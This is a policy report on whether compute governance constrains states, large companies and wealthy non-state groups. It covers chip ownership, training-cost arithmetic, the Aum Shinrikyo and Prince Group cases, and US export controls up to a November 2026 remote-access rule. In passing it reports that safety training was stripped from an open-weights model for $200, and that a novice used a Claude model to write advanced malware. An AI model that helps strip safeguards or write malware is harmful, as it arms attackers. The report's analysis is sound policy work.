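# Whom compute governance constrains: states, large companies and well-resourced non-state actors

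## What compute governance is and whom it could bind

Compute governance is the effort to steer artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. "Compute" means both computing power and the chips that supply it. Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a body of data, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it performs well. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Governments can restrict who may buy these chips, require companies that rent them out to identify their customers, or attach legal duties to training runs above a certain size. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers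 of models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

Compute governance rules apply most naturally to governments and large technology companies, because they hold hundreds of thousands of chips. A common claim is that the rules do little to constrain other well-funded actors, such as criminal enterprises, sects, armed groups and very rich individuals. Some of the best support for that claim comes from people who favour compute governance.

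### Why chips make a good handle

The fullest case for governing compute is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and several universities. They compare compute with the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and find that compute has four properties the others mostly lack.

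Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs a large building full of chips with a heavy supply of power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 H100s (the Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a common yardstick) draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that an observer who finds one still does not know what is running in it.

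Compute is also excludable. Anyone who wants to run a calculation must own a chip or rent time on one, and whoever holds the chip can cut the user off. A published algorithm is not excludable, because anyone can copy it for free. Compute is also quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and an inspector can calculate how much computation a given number of them could perform. There is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

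The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips (GPUs) at more than 90%. Nvidia's lead in chip design looks smaller when other kinds of AI chip are counted. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* cites estimates that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google 25.4%. But TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals, so manufacturing remains the bottleneck. Newcomers can't ease it quickly because new factories take years, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center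 for a New American Security (CNAS), which describes chip production as the factor now limiting the whole AI build-out.

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for compute governance. Visibility means knowing who is developing what, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what, through subsidies or export controls. Enforcement means making people obey a rule, for instance by limiting how many chips can work together, or by building chips so that a dangerous run needs several parties' consent. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the engineering readiness of twenty such mechanisms. Those that a government could deploy today are mostly for monitoring or paperwork, such as cloud billing records, physical inspection and export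 licences. Devices within the chip that would stop it from working still need research.

### Who has the chips now

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of who holds AI compute. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American data-centre operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

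The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also counts companies based in China, whoever controls them, so it does not measure what the Chinese state owns. The shares are somewhat different when compute is counted by location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records. Other governments also want a share. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* cites a CNAS estimate that state-backed AI projects outside those two countries grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025.

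Some leading AI developers own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of them from cloud companies. A rule on chip owners would therefore reach these two developers through their cloud providers. By the same estimates, the top five developers together had the use of about 6 million H100-equivalents, out of about 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide. Well over half of all AI compute was therefore used for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements or serving ordinary cloud customers.

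A rich criminal group would not be listed by name in these figures. It would be hidden in the "significant minority" of compute that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns to unspecified other owners, or among the many customers of a large cloud company. The total amount of compute around it is also growing, since new capacity doubles about every nine months.

### Three kinds of actor

In this report, a state is a government and the bodies it directs, including ministries, armed forces, intelligence services and national laboratories. A large company is a business whose registered identity, assets and staff are within a regulator's reach, so fines and court orders can affect it. A well-resourced non-state actor is a group or person with millions of dollars or more to spend that is neither acting for a government nor operating as a large company under regulation. Criminal enterprises can fall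 into this last category, and Sastry and colleagues warn that they might steal a model and run it. Such groups are hard to monitor, and legal penalties deter them less.

Some actors are hard to classify. A government can work through a proxy, such as an armed group or a nominally private band of hackers that it pays or merely tolerates. A criminal enterprise can register a front company that looks to a chip dealer like any other customer. Proposals for checking cloud customers therefore cover more than the name on the contract. In Ansari's account, they also cover beneficial ownership (who really owns the business), key personnel and the stated purpose of the work. It makes sense to classify these actors by who directs them and who benefits, whatever their paperwork shows, so a trading firm that exists only to buy chips for a crime syndicate belongs with the syndicate, and one that buys for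 an army belongs with the state.

### Three meanings of "constrain"

People who disagree about whether compute rules "constrain" such groups often use the word in different senses. In the weakest sense, a rule constrains an actor if its wording covers that actor. A law that applies to "any person" who trains a model above a certain size covers a sect as well as Google. In a stronger sense, a rule constrains the sect only if the regulator would find out that it was training a model. In the strongest sense, the rule stops the actor in practice, either outright or by making the project so slow and expensive that the group gives up or settles for less.

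Ansari found that the compute rules and voluntary schemes in the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, and that none of the three had an independent technical means of checking them. Self-reporting works tolerably well for a company with auditors, shareholders and a public reputation, but much less well for a group that has no intention of reporting anything. Export controls have a related weakness. They depend on officials being able to trace chips after they are sold, notice shipments rerouted through third countries, and stop barred customers from renting the same computing power online, but the controls themselves don't provide any of these abilities.

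The senses come apart in the other direction too. A shortage of chips can stop a buyer whom no rule mentions.

Compute governance can also stop actors to different degrees. In discussing chips with built-in controls, Ansari separates commercial firms, well-resourced non-state actors and nation-states as adversaries, and argues that for the first two groups the protection need not be perfect as long as evasion costs more than compliance. That is a reasonable standard for a firm that could lawfully get the AI model it wants. It fits a criminal group less well, because a group that wants a model for an attack has no lawful option to compare with evasion.

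### How much compute a model takes

Whether a group is likely to attract notice depends on how many chips it needs and for how long. The measure of a training run is its total of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A simple formula turns that total into chip-hours, the number of hours the work would take on one chip:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600)

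A training run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2023, would take about 7 million chip-hours on H100s. This assumes a utilisation (the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves) of 40%. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training, so in an hour each chip does 990 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds, or about 1.43 × 10^18 operations. Dividing 10^25 by that gives the number of chip-hours.

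The table applies this to clusters of three sizes. It also includes totals of 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, the reporting thresholds in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (revoked in January 2025). The lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

| Chips (H100) | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 year | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 292 days | 8 years |
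| 20,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days | 146 days |

These times understate how long larger clusters would take, since utilisation tends to fall as developers spread a run over more chips. Even so, a single eight-chip server cannot train a GPT-4, but it can do 10^23 operations in a year.

At the long-term rental price Sastry and colleagues used, about $5.60 an hour for an H100, 7 million chip-hours cost about $39 million and 10^23 FLOP cost about $390,000. A rich criminal organisation could afford either, though the larger would be a serious commitment. Doing the larger job in 90 days would take about 3,250 chips drawing about 4 megawatts, as much power as roughly three thousand American homes use. A utility company would notice that demand, but the cluster would hold only about 0.02% of the world's AI compute and be far smaller than those leading developers now use. It would also become easier to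 hide as other data centres grow.

### Why the amount keeps falling

For a given level of ability, all of these totals change. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy *f_h(i)* operations, depending on the price of hardware. The quality of the algorithms determines how much performance those operations produce, *p = f_a(f_h(i))*. Both functions improve over time because chips get cheaper for the work they do and researchers find more efficient ways of training.

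A given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. This is the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year. This performance effect benefits everyone, including those who were already ahead. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with an imaginary "Capability X". At first nobody can train a model that has it. Then a large investor can, later a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual with a modest budget. By then the large investor has a much better model.

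The speed of the access effect matters most for policy. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a two-hundredfold fall in four years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If the cost of the $39 million run above fell at either of those rates, it would be between $200,000 and $400,000 after four years. This is only an illustration, because older and smaller models may have had more waste to remove. The leading developers now publish much less about their methods, which slows the spread by keeping some efficiency gains in-house for a time. But some developers publish their models' weights and thieves may steal others, which makes the spread faster than in the basic model, where each actor has only what it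 trains itself.

The performance effect protects a leader's advantage only while models can still improve and the improvements make a practical difference. After that, followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large investors could use their better models for defence, such as by finding weaknesses in software before attackers do, but they doubt that this works everywhere. In biology, a very capable model may still not quickly find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design.

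The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever model is currently best. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target, and can concentrate on the largest and most expensive training runs, which keep growing. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The access effect makes this kind of target harder to regulate each year. Toner observes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

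She argues against a proposal to keep misusable AI from terrorists, partly by tracking chips. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and they would catch a smaller and smaller share of offenders. She writes that export controls are "useless" for preventing someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build a world-class cluster.

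### Where the claim comes from

Sastry and colleagues, who argue for compute governance, had already identified a similar limit. Some models need little compute because they do one thing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, which eight H100s can do in a year. Others become dangerous after training. One team spent $200 and used a single GPU to remove the safety training from a Meta language model whose weights were public. Running a finished model also takes far less compute than training it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute measures cannot reliably reach the hardware someone could use to create a low-compute model or run a few copies of it, and that other policies have to deal with such models.

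Sastry and colleagues also advise governments to leave small-scale compute unregulated, because checks on small users would expose private activity, burden harmless research and give officials power over a resource that almost everyone uses. Large AI installations are much easier to regulate. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Small-scale compute therefore stays outside regulation partly because regulators cannot control all of it and partly because Sastry and colleagues think they should not try. They call the compute that remains outside "ungovernable" and propose using governable compute to build defences against it in good time.

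This is the best source for the claim that compute rules miss rich non-state groups, but it doesn't fully support that claim. It is about quantities of compute and makes no general finding about kinds of actor. A crime syndicate that needed 7 million chip-hours would have to buy or rent thousands of chips, and would be about as likely to be noticed as a start-up that did the same. A government laboratory that needed only 10^23 FLOP would be about as hard to spot as a syndicate that needed the same amount. The rules would miss a rich non-state group if its goal took little compute, if it could disguise a large purchase, or if it didn't need to train a model.

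Control of a scarce physical input does, however, seem able to bind groups that ignore the law. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium and point out that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years of nuclear weapons, probably in part because materials are controlled. They also note that the comparison is weaker for trained models, because a group that knows how a bomb works still needs uranium, whereas a group that gets a model's weights can skip the 7 million chip-hours of training and needs only enough chips to run it.

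## What wealthy non-state groups have managed: Aum Shinrikyo and the Prince Group

A group that wanted to train a large model would need money, hardware and skilled people, and if its purpose were criminal, it would also need to keep the work secret until it finished. Aum Shinrikyo and the Prince Group show how much of this a rich organisation can get without a government behind it. Aum, a Japanese religious sect, made nerve gas and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. US prosecutors charged the chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, in October 2025 over a vast online fraud. Aum's history is fairly well established, because Japanese courts convicted its leaders and some of them later talked to researchers, but much of what follows about the Prince Group is allegation.

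### Aum's money and scientists

The fullest account of Aum's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for CNAS. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed current and former members, including some on death row, between 2008 and 2012.

Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 and turned it into a religion. Followers who took monastic vows handed over everything they owned. In 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and legal protection from state interference. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan (Bleek, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Its reported assets were more than $1 billion (Los Angeles Times, 2001). A training run of 10^25 FLOP, at $39 million, would cost about 4% of that.

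Asahara also attracted scientists, many through university lectures. His inner circle included Hideo Murai, a physicist who had done research at Kobe Steel; Seiichi Endo, who had researched viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University; Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor; and Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 votes. He concluded that the public was not worth saving and told his lieutenants to obtain botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known.

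### Why the germs failed and the gas worked

Within months the sect had made perhaps hundreds of tonnes of liquid that its members believed contained the toxin. They sprayed it from trucks near parliament, the Imperial Palace and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill or noticed the spraying. One member slipped into a production tank, nearly drowned and showed no symptoms. In 1993 the sect tried anthrax, which also hurt nobody because the bacteria came from a harmless strain used to vaccinate livestock.

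Danzig and colleagues could not determine why the botulinum effort failed, but their possible causes include a weak strain, contamination and poor storage. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their study, thinks it most likely that the sect never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Part of the reason was that Endo, who ran the biological programme, did not want to order bacteria from an official collection, because investigators could have traced the order. He had also trained on viruses rather than bacteria. The sect did not replace him, because his rank came largely from his religious standing and his fundraising.

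Tsuchiya's chemistry went much better. He read the published literature and within about a month had made a small amount of sarin, a nerve agent. Danzig and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. A trained person can get one kind from books, while the other comes only with practice, which they compare to learning a sport or a foreign language. Making a chemical weapon relied more on book knowledge, and making a biological one relied more on practice. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig on biology: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

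The sect failed at large-scale manufacture even in chemistry. Its leaders ordered the production of 70 tonnes of sarin and built a factory for it, with computerised controls and about a hundred workers. The United Nations later put the cost at $30 million, roughly three-quarters of the price of the 10^25 FLOP training run. The factory never produced any finished sarin. Danzig and colleagues thought in their first edition that it had, but changed their minds after more interviews. Nakagawa blamed managers who tried to scale up a laboratory process without the necessary engineering, but he thought the sect would have succeeded within a few more years.

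All the sarin Aum used therefore came from laboratories. In June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto, targeting judges who were about to rule on a case involving the sect, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 five members punctured bags of it on Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died and more than 6,000 sought treatment, though Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical injuries. The sect had made the subway batch in a hurry, and it was about half as potent as the one used in Matsumoto.

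Aum also wanted nuclear weapons but made almost no progress towards them. It bought a sheep station of about 500,000 acres in Western Australia, apparently to look for uranium. When Asahara and 24 followers flew there in September 1993, customs officers confiscated chemicals from their luggage. Australia refused them visas for a second trip, and the sect sold the station a year later. Aum reportedly had a billion dollars and still had to look for its own ore, which fits the view that controlling a scarce material can constrain people who ignore the law. This is weak evidence, though, because the search consisted of a single eight-day visit.

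### Six years of warnings

Aum committed its first murder in February 1989, when members strangled a man who wanted to leave. That November they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Investigators found an Aum badge in their home, but police did not visit the sect for 16 days, by which time Asahara had left for Germany. In October 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, but did not know the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. In 1993 neighbours complained about the smell from the anthrax site in Tokyo. Police collected samples there, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto attack, the police concentrated on one of the victims, who kept weedkiller at home.

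By the end of 1994 the police had much better evidence. Soil from outside the sarin factory contained a chemical that pointed to sarin production, and a newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995. But Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police needed to connect the sect to a particular murder, assault or kidnapping. They eventually found a fingerprint that tied a member to a kidnapping, and planned a raid for 22 March. The sect learned of the plan and attacked on 20 March.

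In this case the authorities detected the activity before they had a rule that covered it. Compute rules more often have the opposite problem, because they cover everyone but the authorities have no way to find out who is breaking them. Aum could get as far as it did only because, for a while, the authorities had neither a rule against its activity nor a way to detect it.

Danzig and colleagues conclude that policing had some effect. Fear of prosecution never changed the sect's aims, but the 1990 arrests frightened it into dismantling its weapons sites, and the 1995 newspaper report made it destroy its stock of sarin. The subway attack would probably have killed many more people if the sect had still had that stock. However, the prospect of a raid also prompted the attack. Danzig and colleagues think that a factory the size of the sect's would be harder to build unnoticed today, but that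 newer small-scale equipment makes a modest operation easier to hide. Similarly, reaching a given level of AI ability takes fewer chips each year.

### The charges against the Prince Group

On 14 October 2025 a federal court in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment charging Chen Zhi, the founder and chairman of Prince Holding Group, with conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money (Department of Justice, *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*). Prosecutors allege that he directed compounds across Cambodia where the group held workers against their will and made them run "pig butchering" scams. In these scams, the scammer befriends a stranger online over weeks or months, then talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Faegre Drinker's *Pig Butchering, Phone Farms, and a $15 Billion Forfeiture* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case,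 says the scheme ran for nearly a decade.

Fox Business' *Billions in bitcoin seized by DOJ from massive 'pig butchering' crypto scam* reports that Chen and his associates allegedly made up to $30 million a day at one point. At that rate, the 10^25 FLOP run would cost them less than a day and a half of income.

Alongside the indictment, the department filed a claim to about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, this is the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. Faegre Drinker gives the total as 12,271 bitcoin, which must be a misprint, because each coin would then be worth over $1.2 million, about ten times the market price.

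The bitcoin was already in US custody when the department filed its claim, but a court still had to decide who owned it. In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues the property itself and must persuade a court that the property is the proceeds of crime or was used to commit it. Other people can also claim the property, and the government can win without convicting the owner. In October 2025, no court had ruled on the bitcoin or tried the charges against Chen.

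CyberScoop's *Officials crack down on Southeast Asia cybercrime networks, seize $15B* reports that the United States also imposed sanctions on the group, its associates and affiliated businesses. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to deal with anyone on the list, which would stop a listed company from renting chips from an American cloud provider under its own name. They took effect immediately, without waiting for a verdict. If the allegations are true, the Prince Group was a criminal enterprise that had the paperwork of a large company, and before the sanctions a chip dealer who checked only that paperwork would have approved it as a customer.

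### Why bitcoin machines don't help

*$15B in Bitcoin Seized in Crackdown on Alleged Prince Group Scam* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), which summarises a report in *Wired*, says the group may also have used computing hardware to launder money, by mining bitcoin. Miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger, and the network pays the winner in new coins. These coins have no past owners, so they appeal to anyone who wants to hide where money came from.

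A mining machine runs a single scrambling function, called SHA-256, on one guess after another until the output falls below a target. Its chips are built to run only that function. Training an AI model mostly involves multiplying large tables of fractional numbers, and it needs fast memory to hold them and fast links to pass results between chips. Mining chips have no circuits for this multiplication and new software cannot add them, so a warehouse full of mining machines counts as zero H100-equivalents.

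A mining business does have a site with a large power supply, and contacts who sell, ship and install computing equipment in bulk. A modern mining machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so a small mining operation of about 1,150 machines uses the 4 megawatts needed to do the 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. Its owner would still have to find about 3,250 AI chips, better cooling and fast networking, but would already have the electricity, which is often the slowest part of a data centre to arrange.

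### What each group had, and what it lacked

The table sets the two groups against the four things a training run would require. The right-hand column rests on allegations.

| | Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | Prince Group, to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Reportedly over $1 billion | Up to $30 million a day at one point; $15 billion in bitcoin |
| Hardware | Factory equipment and chemicals, but no nuclear material | Phones in bulk and possibly mining machines; no evidence of AI chips |
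| Skilled people | A few scientists, some outside their field | A large workforce, partly forced; specialists unknown |
| Secrecy | Weapons work hidden until 1994 | Scheme ran for nearly a decade before charges |

Money was not the main obstacle for either group, and ordinary hardware was not the main obstacle for Aum. The sect set up front companies to buy its chemicals, rented a chemical reactor from a well-known Japanese company, and ran a hospital that gave it a plausible reason to order laboratory supplies. Its suppliers saw legal goods going to a legal business. The sect got stuck when it needed something it couldn't innocently explain, such as uranium or a lethal strain of anthrax. AI chips are closer to the chemicals in this respect, because thousands of ordinary companies want them, but they are closer to uranium in being scarce and made by very few firms.

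Aum had trouble combining skill with secrecy. According to Danzig and colleagues, keeping the weapons work within a small trusted circle protected the secret but meant choosing scientists from among believers, whatever their training. Secrecy also kept out anyone who could have told the leaders that Endo's product was useless. When Tsuchiya, the ablest chemist, objected to the amount of sarin the leaders wanted, they built the factory anyway. Danzig and colleagues expect a group with government backing to do much better, because a state has a larger workforce and can bring in outside experts. This access to skilled people is the clearest difference between states and other actors in the Aum case, and it has little to do with money.

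The need for hands-on experience would apply to AI too, though perhaps less strongly. Much of how to train a model is in published papers and free software, but relatively few engineers have kept thousands of chips working together for months. Aum Shinrikyo's failed factory shows how hard scaling up can be. But AI now supplies some expertise itself. *The Asymmetry of Adaptation*, Berger's working paper on non-state groups, describes a novice who used one of Anthropic's Claude models to write malware with features well beyond a beginner's skill.

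A group could also avoid the dilemma by hiding its work behind an open business, as the Prince Group allegedly did, rather than inside a closed community, as Aum did. A company can advertise for engineers, sign a lease and order chips without explaining why, and the engineers would not have to know who the real customer was. But officials can also put a company on a sanctions list and seize its assets, and the Prince Group allegedly lost $15 billion that way.

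### Have such groups tried to train a large model?

Aum's programmes ended in 1995, long before large language models existed, and the American charges against Chen are for fraud and money laundering, so neither case is evidence of an attempt to develop one. Berger's examples of criminals and armed groups using AI mostly involve existing tools. They include news bulletins with AI-generated presenters made for the Islamic State, and WormGPT and FraudGPT, which their sellers market for crime and which run on openly available models.

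Berger argues that a group needing its own model would struggle to get both the data and the compute, though a well-funded organisation such as al-Qaeda would have a more realistic chance than a small one. His example is a system that lets a drone recognise armoured vehicles, which would need thousands of pictures from many angles. The data may well be hard to collect, but compute seems a much smaller obstacle for such a narrow model, given how cheap image classifiers had become to train by 2021. Compute becomes a serious obstacle for a general model on the scale of GPT-4, but a criminal group would rarely need to train one when it can download a capable model for free.

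Even if no attempt had come to light, that would be little evidence that nobody had made one. In 1990 Aum sprayed central Tokyo with what it believed was a deadly poison, and the authorities did not notice. A training run leaves more records, such as chip orders, electricity bills and cloud invoices, but they look the same as a start-up's until someone asks what the model is for.

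## US chip export controls and the November 2026 rule on remote access

US export controls, the main legal limit on who may buy AI chips, require sellers to find out where a customer has its headquarters. A seller who cannot tell a criminal group's chip order from a start-up's will learn only what the law requires it to find out. A few older provisions concern the customer's intentions, but they depend on what the seller already knows.

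### From October 2022 to the January 2026 relaxation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, first controlled AI chips in October 2022, to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. It amended the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to send controlled items to certain places or people, or for certain uses. The regulations cover shipments out of the United States, later shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover many foreign goods that depend on American technology, so most advanced chips made in Taiwan are subject to American law wherever they go.

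BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's, are in the most tightly controlled category.

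Chinese companies could easily avoid a control on shipments to China alone by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore tightened the October 2022 rules with a test based on headquarters. It required a licence for chips going anywhere in the world if the customer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. By 2026, exporters also needed a licence to send chips to any customer in about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

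In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence by default for exports of advanced chips to any foreign country, with exceptions for destinations and buyers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered safe. It also put a new control on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Of all the US controls, this came closest to covering private groups of any nationality. Even so, a customer outside the embargoed countries could have bought 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. By the chip-hours formula, that many chips can do 10^25 FLOP in about 172 days. A crime syndicate could therefore have bought enough chips in one year for a training run half the size of GPT-4's without a licence.

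The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally repealed it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The administration also relaxed the controls on China. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to send advanced chips there. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half the shipments of that product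 to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are exported. The application must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

This relief did not extend to Chinese companies' foreign branches. A firm in Shanghai can now apply for H200s with some chance of approval, but its Frankfurt subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial.

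### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting time on them in someone else's data centre. BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that advice as widely cited. The October 2023 rule did cover chips sent abroad "for" a Chinese company, but it did not say whether this included chips sent to a data centre in Malaysia that merely served such a company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, as data centres were built there to sell computing time to China.

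BIS responded in mid-November 2026 with an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency takes comments. It took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

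The main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from the restricted places. As before, a company is from a restricted place if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS reviews applications case by case. BIS exempts computing power that runs only "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

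BIS counts computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and work as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally. A provider therefore cannot stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among connected buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence can also be necessary when the data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

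The obligation continues after delivery. If an operator that bought its chips to serve European customers later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

To enforce these controls, BIS requires chip sellers to obtain details of a data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks before shipping, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The regulations already define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*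 (2026) points out, so avoiding the facts would not reliably protect a seller.

The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where every delivery of advanced chips needs a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report. In the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

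Data centres that were already renting above the limit to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence by the deadline.

BIS also claims that some of this business was already illegal because the October 2023 control applied where a restricted company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that violated that control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable, and WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend its powers to cloud computing. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but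 it has not become law.

### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS did not express its limit in chips, but the National Law Review's lawyers calculated that a data centre exceeds 12 million TPP with 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer B200s, 334 are enough. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s draw a little under one megawatt.

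Dividing the same 12 million by 16, the bit length of the numbers being processed, gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10^22 a day at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take just over 385 days, and one of 10^26 FLOP more than ten years. But a run of 10^23 FLOP, the total above which the 2023 executive order required reports on biological models, would take about four days.

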